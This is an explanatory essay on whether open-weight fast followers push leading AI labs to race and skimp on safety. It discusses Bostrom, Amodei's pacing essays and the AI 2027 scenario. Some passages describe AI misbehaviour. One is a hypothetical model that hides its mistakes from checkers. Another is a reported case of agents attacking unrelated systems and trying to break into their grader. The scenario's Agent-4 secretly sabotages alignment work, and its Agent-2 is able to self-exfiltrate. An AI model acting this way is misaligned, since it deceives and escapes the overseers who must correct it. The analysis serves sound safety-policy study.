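# Open-Weight Fast Followers and the Leading AI Lab's Incentive to Cut Safety Corners

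## Background: leads, open-weight followers and the two predictions

An open-weight fast follower is an AI developer that matches the leading developer's earlier level within months and then publishes its model for anyone to download. In 2026 the leading labs are American companies that keep their best models closed, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the prominent open-weight followers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how these followers affect the leader. Some expect a leader with a close rival to skimp on safety to stay ahead, while others expect a leader to see less point in hurrying if its advances soon become nearly free to everyone.

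A hypothetical lab has a model six months ahead of anything its rivals can build. In testing, its engineers find that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking its work. They estimate that a proper repair will take four months, during which the lab would have to stop making its models more capable. The lab could do this and still be two months ahead. But before the work starts, a rival publishes an open-weight model much better than anyone expected, and the lead shrinks to three months. The same repair would now leave the lab one month behind. Its managers can repair the model fully and lose first place, stop after three months with the repair unfinished, or carry on with the model as it is.

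This calculation assumes that the rival keeps advancing at the same speed while the lab makes no progress, and that being first is worth protecting. Much of the disagreement about open followers is about these two assumptions.

### The terms

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones, which traditionally also have public code and data so that others can rebuild them from scratch. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* makes the same distinction and places closed models at the opposite extreme from open source, with the provider keeping full control over deployment and use.

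The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, and the leader is the lab that has them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each with a capability expressed as a single number. The frontier is the higher of the two numbers, and the firm strictly below it is the follower. A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current level. Observers usually estimate it by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The two figures agree only if the follower takes as long to get from that level to the leader's current one as the leader did.

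The safety margin is the part of a lead that the leader could spend on safety work without a rival overtaking it. In the example, it is at most six months at first and three afterwards, and less in practice because no lab knows exactly how far behind its rivals are. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans for making AI safe by how much time each would have: ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company has only its own lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a company lead of one to twelve months and a leader inclined to continue even at a large risk of losing control of its systems. The four-month repair in the example would not fit within the shortest company lead in either source.

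The safety tax, or alignment tax, is what a lab gives up to make a system safer (alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend). The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* includes extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance, development cost and delay before deployment. His figures come from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. He guesses that aligning it cost 5–20% of what its base model, GPT-3, had cost to develop. The process took about nine months the first time, and he estimated that it would take about three once the tools existed. Those numbers are old, but they suggest that the delay can shrink with practice. A leading lab can compare this delay directly with its lead.

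Racing means developing at full speed whatever the state of safety work, while pacing means limiting capability growth to a rate that safety work can keep up with. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm picks a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate between the two. When two firms are level with the threshold, they pace by advancing at that same rate. The term "pacing" entered public debate on 28 July 2026, when, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He adds that pacing does not mean halting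 training.

A lab can cut corners in several ways, some much easier to see than others. It can shorten the testing before a release or ship with weaker safeguards, such as looser filters on dangerous requests. Leike gives an early example of the temptation to weaken safeguards. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions, and Stable Diffusion, a rival with public weights and fewer restrictions, was more widely used, although he warns that the products also differed in other ways. A lab can also move researchers and computing power from alignment to capability, which outsiders may not notice for years. Finally, it can use a new model inside the company before testing it properly, which matters even if the public never gets the model. During a test that involved no product launch, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried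 to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei cites this incident as one of his reasons for pacing.

### What an open follower changes

Any close rival shortens a lead, but an open-weight rival also releases a model that cannot be taken back. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights come with "no undo button", because people copy them indefinitely and can remove the built-in safeguards with a little further training, at small cost. A closed rival can still restrict or withdraw a model if a regulator insists or its managers change their minds. Once a capability is available in open weights, a leader's caution about the same capability protects much less. Özcan and colleagues point to 2025, when Anthropic warned that its model Opus 4 might help people make chemical or biological weapons, while DeepSeek's openly available R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. They concede that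 general benchmarks do not measure that danger, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The second difference is price. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that training an advanced model takes enormous resources but reproducing it afterwards is cheap. A closed follower controls access to its model, so it can charge enough to recover the cost of training. Any company with suitable computers can offer an open-weight model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models describes harmless ones as a public good that costs users nothing beyond the computing power. *Frenar la IA suena a proteger a la humanidad*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that text from DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs 150 times less than text from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This compares a light,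 cheap model with a flagship, so it overstates the discount for equal quality.

Other labs can also build on an open model. Xataka counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main public repository. Most are surely minor variants, but one strong open release can still help several trailing labs improve at once, whereas a closed release mainly helps the lab that built it.

How quickly a lab catches up is a separate question from whether it releases its weights. Part of a follower's speed comes from drafting, which means progressing more easily because someone else has gone first. One way to draft is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic says that distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier, and a lab that distils can keep the resulting model closed. Labs also move between open and closed releases. Özcan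 and colleagues mention commercial motives for openness, such as making one layer of the business cheap to raise demand for another, and those motives can change. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Chinese labs already seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

### The two predictions

The intensifying prediction is that a close open-weight follower makes the leader race harder. A short lead leaves little time to test and fix a model before a rival catches up, so the leader would release sooner and test less. Anthropic expects that if American and Chinese labs were nearly level, firms on both sides would feel pressure to release models faster, without first taking prudent safety measures. Open weights add to the pressure because they help other labs catch up too.

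The relaxing prediction is that the same follower leaves the leader with less to gain from speed, so the leader races less and has less reason to skip safety work. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, a LessWrong post of May 2024, argues that labs spend heavily to be ahead because being ahead is profitable, and that it is less profitable if customers can soon get something almost as good for the cost of running it. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to theft. If the loser of a race can soon steal the winner's weights, winning is worth less and losing does less harm to the loser.

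### Why both can be true

The two predictions concern how long a lead lasts and how much it is worth, and the leader's expected loss from spending a month on safety depends on both. Suppose a lead is worth 100 in any unit, and the nearest follower is far enough behind that a month's delay carries a 10% chance of losing the lead. The expected loss is then 10. A closer follower raises the chance to 50% and the expected loss to 50. If that follower also gives its models away and the lead is then worth only 10, the expected loss drops to 5, which is less than with the distant follower. If the lead is still worth 40, the expected loss is 20, and the leader hurries more than it did with the distant follower. These figures are made up, but real ones could produce either result.

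How much a lead is worth depends on where its value comes from. Much of it may be flow profit, the income a lab earns continuously while competition goes on. The LessWrong post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race* works through this case with a single closed lab. Let *f*(*x*) be what a customer would pay per day for a model trained at cost *x*. If the best open model cost *x* and the lab's own model cost *y*, the lab can charge at most *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*), so a better open model reduces its revenue. This alone does not weaken the lab's incentive to upgrade, because moving to a better model that cost *z* earns an extra *f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*), which does not depend on *x*. The return on upgrading falls only if an open model better than the lab's current one is coming, because once it arrives, the lab can charge only for the upgraded model's advantage over it. The post also lists what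 this calculation omits, and several of the omissions matter a great deal for the present question, including prestige, rivalry among several closed labs, and the help that open models give to anyone training a new one.

The other possibility is a decisive prize, a one-time gain for whoever first reaches some capability. For a government, that might mean lasting military superiority. A commenter on the same post thinks that open models probably weaken the profit motive for racing but can strengthen the strategic one. In the commenter's view, a state that had given up on catching the leader may study an open release and decide to try after all. Copying also does little to reduce a prize that the winner collects in the first few weeks. People disagree about whether such a prize exists. Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubts that the first to build AGI (artificial general intelligence,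 roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do) would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but it also calls a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 enormously advantageous.

How long a lead lasts can vary, as can its value. If the follower in the example depends on the leader's work and slows to half speed once the leader stops, it takes six months to close the three-month gap, which is long enough for the four-month repair. Neither prediction covers whether the lab would then make the repair or use the time for something more profitable.

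### What the evidence can show

Informal arguments and published scenarios of how AGI might arrive are useful for laying out a chain of cause and effect and finding missing steps. But a plausible story doesn't show how often events would go that way.

Formal models do better on consistency, because a reader can check which assumption produces which result, but they cover a narrow set of circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and the follower gets no help from the leader's progress. The safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. A firm in that model can therefore use a lead to wait but not to do additional safety research, which is how many safety researchers hope a lead would be used. Experiments in which people play a race for small stakes test whether people respond to incentives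 as such models assume, but a player with a few dollars at risk is in a very different position from a company board.

Measurements of the lag are firmer, though they mostly compare past releases, and a leader may have something better in-house. They also vary by task, with a 2024 estimate that Özcan and colleagues cite ranging from 5 to 22 months. We can't tell how a leader responds to a short lag just by measuring the lag.

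The labs' conduct is the most direct evidence on the question, but also the hardest to interpret. A lab might delay a model or shorten its tests because of an open follower, but also because of closed rivals, accidents or government pressure, and outsiders see little of what happens to alignment research or internal use. The labs also have a stake in the explanations they give. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and says that protecting its business from competition has never been its goal. Xataka observes that a closed lab could easily meet most of what Amodei proposes for pacing because it controls every copy of its model, and that an open lab could not.

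## Would a leading lab spend a secure lead on safety?

Much of the worry about open followers rests on a hope about the leader. A careful lab that is far enough ahead could slow down as its models become dangerous, finish its safety work and still be in first place. If other labs soon publish comparable models, it no longer has the time. The argument has five premises:

1. Safety work takes time that the lab could otherwise spend on making its models more capable.
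2. A leader that can afford this time is willing to give it up.
3. The leader knows roughly how far ahead it is.
4. The extra months reduce the risk from its models.
5. Open diffusion, meaning the spread of capable models through published weights, shortens the lead.

The fifth premise implies no loss of safety unless the others hold, because a leader that would never spend its lead on safety loses no safety work when the lead shrinks. The size of the loss also depends on how much of the lead would have gone to safety. Suppose open followers cut a lead by three months. A leader that would have spent half of that time on safety loses about six weeks of safety work, while one that would have spent a twentieth loses four or five days. Researchers elsewhere may also learn something useful from the open models, which would offset some or all of the loss.

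### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights as soon as practicable. If every developer has the same methods, they differ mainly in computing power and data. He therefore expects that more developers will be near the state of the art and that the race will have a closer finish.

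In a close race, the leader may be unable to pause. Bostrom imagines a control solution, which makes an AI do what its designers intend, that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. A team that pauses for this may lose the lead to a less careful one. Starting early doesn't help if part of the solution can only be invented or installed once the system is highly developed. The number of competitors also matters. In a large enough group, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, and a large group finds it harder to agree that nobody should.

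If a rival is close behind, the leader may also be unable to accept a worse product for the sake of safety. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Only a developer with a comfortable lead could use the safe one until better methods made it as fast, or until the developer had helped arrange a worldwide agreement against launching the faster kind.

He sees several advantages in openness. It makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Developers who expect to share those benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety and more reason to cooperate, which is a version of the relaxing prediction. Openness also lets outsiders work on safety. He adds that requiring developers to be open could slow AI down, because they would earn less from ideas that anyone can copy, although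 he finds the economic research on this inconclusive.

On balance, Bostrom regards the loss of the option to slow down as an important harm, and he favours partial openness. Developers would publish their safety techniques and risk analyses, be open about their goals and governance, and let outsiders contribute to safety work as far as they can without revealing too much of the technology. Publishing code long before the critical stage does little harm, because the code would probably have spread by then anyway. But a developer that keeps the right to stop sharing later can't make a believable promise to share what it eventually builds. Today's open followers have the same problem, since they can stop publishing whenever they like.

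### The lead as a limit on slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that are not pacing themselves will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, to give democracies "breathing room". Zilan Qian quotes the central passage in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

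Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs only six to seven months behind. If Chinese labs kept up their speed, American labs could slow down by about half a year at most without losing their lead. The rest of Amodei's year or two would have to come from a larger lead, an agreement with China, or Chinese labs slowing because they had less new American work to draw on.

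A single lab also can't use its country's whole lead for safety. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab has an American rival two months behind it and a Chinese follower seven months behind, its safety margin is two months, and slowing the Chinese follower adds nothing to it. The lab can use the other five months only if the American labs slow down together. Amodei's plan therefore includes coordination between companies in democratic countries, which he says will need government support because some forms of it are legally difficult.

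The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. The country can do both if it slows China by more than it slows itself, which Amodei's proposals to restrict chip sales and distillation are meant to achieve. But the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. If Beijing responds by spending more on catching up, the United States will lose some of the extra time.

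### The cost of safety work

The first premise is less obvious than it looks, because careless development also wastes time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks, and he suggests it could even match or beat a sprint. If so, a lab wouldn't need a secure lead to be careful, because carelessness wouldn't make it any faster.

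This is probably right about some safety work. A lab with a rival one week behind still has good reason to stop its agents from breaking out of their test environment. The five-premise argument is about safety work that costs the lab more than it saves. There is likely to be a good deal of it, because outsiders bear much of the harm when a model misbehaves, and a lab that counts only its own losses will do too little to prevent that harm. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, though, so the warning is little help in estimating the size of these effects.

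### Willingness to spend the lead

A lead gives a lab time to work on safety, but the lab might prefer to use that time to make money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Amodei, called for slowing it down. The company had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei's worries were not strong enough to make him delay the sale. Karpf grants that the worries are sincere, but he doubts that any company's moral concerns can be aligned with its self-interest, and he concludes that the industry can't be left to restrain itself.

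Selling shares is not in itself a safety shortcut, and the money could pay for alignment research. But shareholders who bought into the leading company will expect its lead to produce revenue, which puts pressure on the company not to spend a month on safety repairs.

A leader may also use its lead to get further ahead. Amodei gives it a respectable reason to do so, since a larger lead allows a longer slowdown later. Qian heard the same reasoning in Washington, where several people said the United States should tighten export controls and measures against distillation so that it would be further ahead and more comfortable with pacing. Nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, and they seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development, because no lead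 would count as large enough. One way Qian mentions to widen the gap is recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks which capabilities a country must lead on, by how much and for how long. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months doesn't answer these questions, because a lead can be enormously advantageous without being large enough for anyone to start spending it on safety. A government that values the advantage may want to keep all of it. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks America must not lose its lead over China. A government with that view might oppose a lab that wanted to spend its share of the lead on safety.

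Parrack's article contains a partial answer to Qian. He thinks America's roughly nine-to-one lead over China in computing power matters more than its few months' lead in research. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, but he estimates that its research is only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because many experiments have to wait for the results of others. The United States could therefore use up some of its lead on safety and security and then match China's research speed with a fraction of its computing power. Or it could set research spending at, say, twice China's, let its lead grow, and use the rest for safety and security.

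With a rule like "twice China's research spending", a country would at least know when it could begin to slow down. Someone would still have to choose the multiple, and people who are frightened of China could ask for three times instead of two, but they would have to name a figure that others could dispute. Parrack also assumes that pacing is good for safety. His figures help show whether the country could slow down without losing its lead, but not whether a lab with spare computing power would use it for safety.

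The most direct reply to the doubters is that Anthropic has sometimes made commercial sacrifices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. One example is a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. Outsiders have only the company's word for the original date, as Tech Trenches complains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the record mixed because Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage and sometimes failed to.

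Even taken at face value, the delay gives the argument only limited support. Anthropic delayed when American rivals were no more than a few months behind, which shows some willingness to use a short lead for safety. But the argument requires that a lab do more safety work when its lead is longer. If a lab's care depends mostly on its managers' convictions, or on how much the last accident frightened them, a longer lead may make little difference.

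Amodei wants Anthropic to improve the whole industry by example and thinks this works better when the company is in the lead, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. A lab that gets ahead in order to be careful may therefore leave everyone, including itself, with less time. Mowshowitz objects that a company can also set a good example from second place, and Amodei accepts that it can to some extent.

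### Knowing the size of the lead

A leader that wants to use its safety margin has to know how large it is. In a ChinaTalk podcast, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That sounds much smaller than ChinaTalk's figure of six to seven months, but a small difference in test scores can take a long time to close, and scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy for every model.

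Qian thinks people would misjudge who is ahead even with good measurements. Chinese models have consistently trailed on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, yet people still say that China is catching up or winning. They often cite facts that have little to do with the frontier, such as China generating about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that Chinese labs are held back by a lack of advanced chips and memory, which more electricity doesn't supply. People also fear hidden advantages that tests would miss. Verification is hard because, as The New Indian Express notes, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

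The premise doesn't require the leader to know the exact size of its lead, however. A leader that believes it is three to nine months ahead can still spend nearly three months on safety. It has no time to spare only if it thinks a rival could already have caught up, in which case it may hurry even if it is well ahead.

Open-weight followers make it easier for the leader to judge its lead. The leader can download an open-weight model on the day it comes out and run whatever tests it likes, whereas it can only guess at a closed rival's unreleased work. The tests give a reliable minimum for what the follower can do, though the follower may have something better in-house. However, a leader that finds the follower closer than it thought may speed up. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities helps society to prepare but worsens the race in some models.

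### What the extra months would buy

Even a willing and well-informed leader might waste the time if its models are too weak for useful alignment research. Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense for this reason. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models, by contrast, offer almost endless insight into how AI goes wrong.

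If useful alignment work needs the newest models, a month spent on it is worth more late in development than early. Who leads also matters a great deal, because for a while only the leader can study the most advanced systems. Bostrom's six months of control work depend on a similar assumption. The leader should then save its lead for the dangerous stage, though it risks no longer having one by that point.

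The same claim implies that a lab that pauses can study only the problems that appear at its current level, and must move on to find later ones. This may be why Amodei wants slower progress but opposes a halt. Four months would be enough for the hypothetical lab to repair a model that hides its mistakes, but the next model might hide them in a way the repair doesn't cover. Extra months would still help, but less than an estimate based on today's known faults would suggest.

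People outside the leading lab could instead do more of the safety work. Someone who has a model's weights can examine its internal calculations and retrain it, while an ordinary customer of a closed model sees little beyond its answers. An open-weight follower therefore gives universities and small research groups a model to experiment on, and the leader can use what they publish without losing time.

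Bostrom argues that secrecy stops outsiders from making a system safer but also from making it more capable, so at first sight the two effects cancel out. He then offers two reasons why openness might still favour safety. First, developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about capability, because a system that doesn't work soon shows it, while an unsafe one may not. Outsiders who are less attached to the project could correct that bias. Second, outsiders may care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it and no one firm can sell it. He notes that the second reason can reverse if the leading group is exceptionally conscientious, because letting in less careful people would dilute its efforts. He argues from psychology and incentives, and does not try to measure how much outsiders contribute.

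The question became a public dispute in July 2026, when dozens of technology companies signed a letter supporting open models and Amodei did not. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports that he disagreed with the letter's claim that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop. His doubts are most convincing for safeguards against misuse, which users can remove from a model they have downloaded. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports his view that open models help both defenders and attackers, but in biology help attackers far more, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years.

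Alignment research is different, because outsiders can probably do useful work on open models. Amodei argues that models have become worth studying since 2023. If so, an open model half a year behind the frontier should be useful too. Shepard and Eastland describe Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, so it is probably advanced enough to learn from. Outsiders would still miss any behaviour that first appears in the newest models, which only the leading labs can study.

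So the two claims are compatible, and the net effect depends on the size of each effect. In the earlier example, a leader that would have put half of its lost three months into safety loses about six weeks of safety work. Diffusion is a net gain on this count only if outside research on open weights is worth more to the leader than those six weeks. A single university group would struggle to match six weeks of a large lab's safety work, but there are many such groups, and they can use a published model for years.

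Partial openness might provide some of this benefit without giving rivals the weights. Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators employee-like access to each frontier company, so they could check its practices and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Bostrom recommends something similar. But only a small number of approved people could do this work, whereas anyone with enough computing power can experiment on an open model.

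### Whether open diffusion shortens the lead

Bostrom's reason for expecting a closer race applies only partly to open weights. He is thinking mainly of developers who publish their methods. In 2026 the leaders mostly keep their methods secret, and the followers publish finished models, which don't include instructions for training a better one. Publishing its weights doesn't bring the nearest follower any closer to the leader. The labs further back gain most, because they can start from the follower's level. Suppose a leader has one rival six months behind and five a year behind. If the nearest rival publishes its model, the leader may soon have six rivals about six months behind, but its lead over the nearest is unchanged.

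That can still make it harder for the leader to slow down. Six rivals are more likely than one to include a reckless lab, and they would find it harder to agree on a common pace. They can also learn from one another's published work and close the remaining gap faster. The fifth premise is therefore easier to defend if it is about how many labs are close behind rather than how close the nearest one is.

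Other routes may matter more than publication. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could absorb much or all of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secret methods. All three would help a closed follower as much as an open one. Amodei (2026) says in *Our position on open-weights models* that his greatest fear is an authoritarian government overtaking the United States, whether or not its models are open. He also thinks distillation can bring Chinese labs close to the frontier but not level with it. If he is right, the leader could stay ahead but might have too little time for a long repair.

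Unequal computing power is another reason to doubt the premise. By Bostrom's own reasoning, the developers with the most computing power and data keep an advantage when everyone has the same methods. America has nine times as much computing power as China, so it could in principle share a good deal of knowledge and still be ahead. Any one American lab has a smaller advantage over its Chinese rivals, and it may have none over other American labs.

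### What evidence would test the premises

All five premises are largely empirical, but the labs hold most of the relevant records. The best evidence on the first would be internal schedules showing how long each safety measure delayed a model, compared with the time lost to accidents and failed training runs. If careful labs took no longer between models than careless ones, the first premise would be doubtful.

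To test willingness, we would want to follow the same lab as its lead grows and shrinks. If the argument is right, the lab will give more of its researchers and computing power to safety when its lead is longer. If it uses them for new products or faster training instead, Karpf's suspicion looks right. A lab could make the test much fairer by announcing in advance how large a lead would make it slow down. We can't decide how large that lead should be from evidence alone, because the answer depends on how one weighs losing control of AI against being overtaken by a rival.

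It is easier to check whether a leading lab knows the size of its lead. Someone with access to the lab's dated estimates of each rival's capabilities could compare them with what the rival later released, and see whether the lab usually overestimated or underestimated its lead.

The fourth premise is harder to test, since nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen. Researchers could reasonably count the serious faults that labs found and fixed during a delay instead, and check whether the fixes still worked on the next model. They could estimate the value of outside research by identifying which of the leading labs' safety methods came from experiments on open weights, and asking whether outsiders could have done the same work with supervised access to a closed model.

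For the fifth, researchers could measure how far each lab trailed the leader before and after a major open release, treating the nearest follower separately from the rest. They would also need to know whether followers maintain their pace when the leader slows down.

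## What published AGI scenarios assume about leads and open followers

No lab has had to decide how to use a lead in the last months before AGI, so we have no record of how leaders behave at that stage. Several groups have instead written scenarios, which are dated stories of how AGI might arrive. Writing one requires deciding how far ahead the leader is, who is behind it and what it does with the time. Scenarios show what some well-informed people find plausible, and may reveal steps that a general argument skips, such as who would order a slowdown.

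### OpenBrain and its followers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is one of the best-known scenarios, published as a forecast rather than a recommendation. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of labs and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose American rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's main Chinese rival, DeepCent, also fictional, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

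In a note on DeepCent's position, Kokotajlo and Lifland mention DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025 that was competitive with OpenAI's o1, released the month before. They think the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI probably had something as good as R1 for some time before it released o1. So they had a real open-weight follower in mind when they set DeepCent's position, but the story never shows DeepCent publishing its own weights.

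An open-weight follower does appear once. In early 2026 several publicly available models, one of them open-weight, match or exceed Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, a stronger model it has been using for its own research. A note implies that OpenBrain released Agent-0 about eight months earlier, so the open model caught up in less time than that. This fits a mild form of the intensifying prediction, since the followers' arrival prompts the leader's next release. It also fits the account of flow profit in which a lab can charge only for what its model adds to a free one. But closed rivals catch up at the same time, so OpenBrain might have released Agent-1 anyway, and nothing in the scenario suggests that it skipped any tests.

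The later release of Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of OpenBrain's best model, is more worrying. In July 2027 the trailing American companies publish models that come close to the automated programmer OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby unsuccessfully for rules that would slow OpenBrain down. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, giving outside evaluators only a week with it before the release. The evaluators retrain it on public data about biological weapons and find that it could guide amateurs through making one. The government believes that terrorists with the model's weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. OpenBrain still releases it, relying on keeping the weights on its own servers and on restrictions that users can't easily talk the model out of. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether the rivals' models are open or closed, so the episode supports the view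 that close followers lead the top lab to shorten testing, but it doesn't single out open ones.

Between the two releases, OpenBrain is comfortably ahead but uses little of its lead for safety work. In January 2027, its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and survive if it escaped. The company withholds the model from the public, supposedly because of the danger but mainly to use it for AI research. Of the 200 OpenBrain researchers who know what the model can do, 140 work on making it more capable and 10 work on alignment.

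### A lead that a rival can steal

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. They use an insider's credentials to copy roughly 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers, all in less than two hours. OpenBrain's lead now looks impossible to protect. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* implies that the company should see less reason to hurry, because a rival can steal whatever it builds next.

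The characters in *AI 2027* draw the opposite conclusion and treat the lead as something to secure again. The theft strengthens the sense of an arms race. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. OpenBrain also closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, which slows its progress only a little. The effort to secure the lead largely succeeds, since China never gets the weights of the next model.

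The theft brings DeepCent closer, although it has less computing power and works at only half OpenBrain's pace. By August 2027 it is two months behind. Two months now represent much more progress than they used to, because both companies use AI to do AI research. Each company's speedup is given as a multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary progress on algorithms that it makes in one week. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so its two-month lead contains between 20 and 50 months of progress at the old rate. DeepCent's multiplier is 10.

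### One lead and two endings

In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its new model, Agent-4, is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the model had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build a more transparent system, even if it is weaker. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. They fear that a pause could give China the lead and "with it, control over the future".

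*AI 2027* splits into two endings at a vote by a joint oversight committee, which the government and OpenBrain set up after a leak to the *New York Times*. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's leader, whose own experts have warned him about misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

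The other ending begins with a 6–4 vote to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their memories, brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers and collects enough evidence to shut the model down. It replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain.

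OpenBrain survives this because the government has already given it more computing power. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the five trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's. By February 2028 it is ahead again, helped by cyberattacks that slow China's progress by 40%. In April it builds superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at every mental task. Some staff beg for more time before this step, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

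In both endings of AI 2027, OpenBrain's lead is two months when the committee votes, so the size of the lead can't explain why the committee slows down in only one of them. In the slowdown ending, the committee acts out of fear of the model and under intense public pressure. When OpenBrain's lead grows to three months, its leaders treat it as a reason to continue, which conflicts with the premise that a leader with enough of a lead to slow down will want to. AI 2027 treats the race ending as more plausible. That ending was written first, and the slowdown ending came from then looking for the most likely way that people could stay in control from the same starting point.

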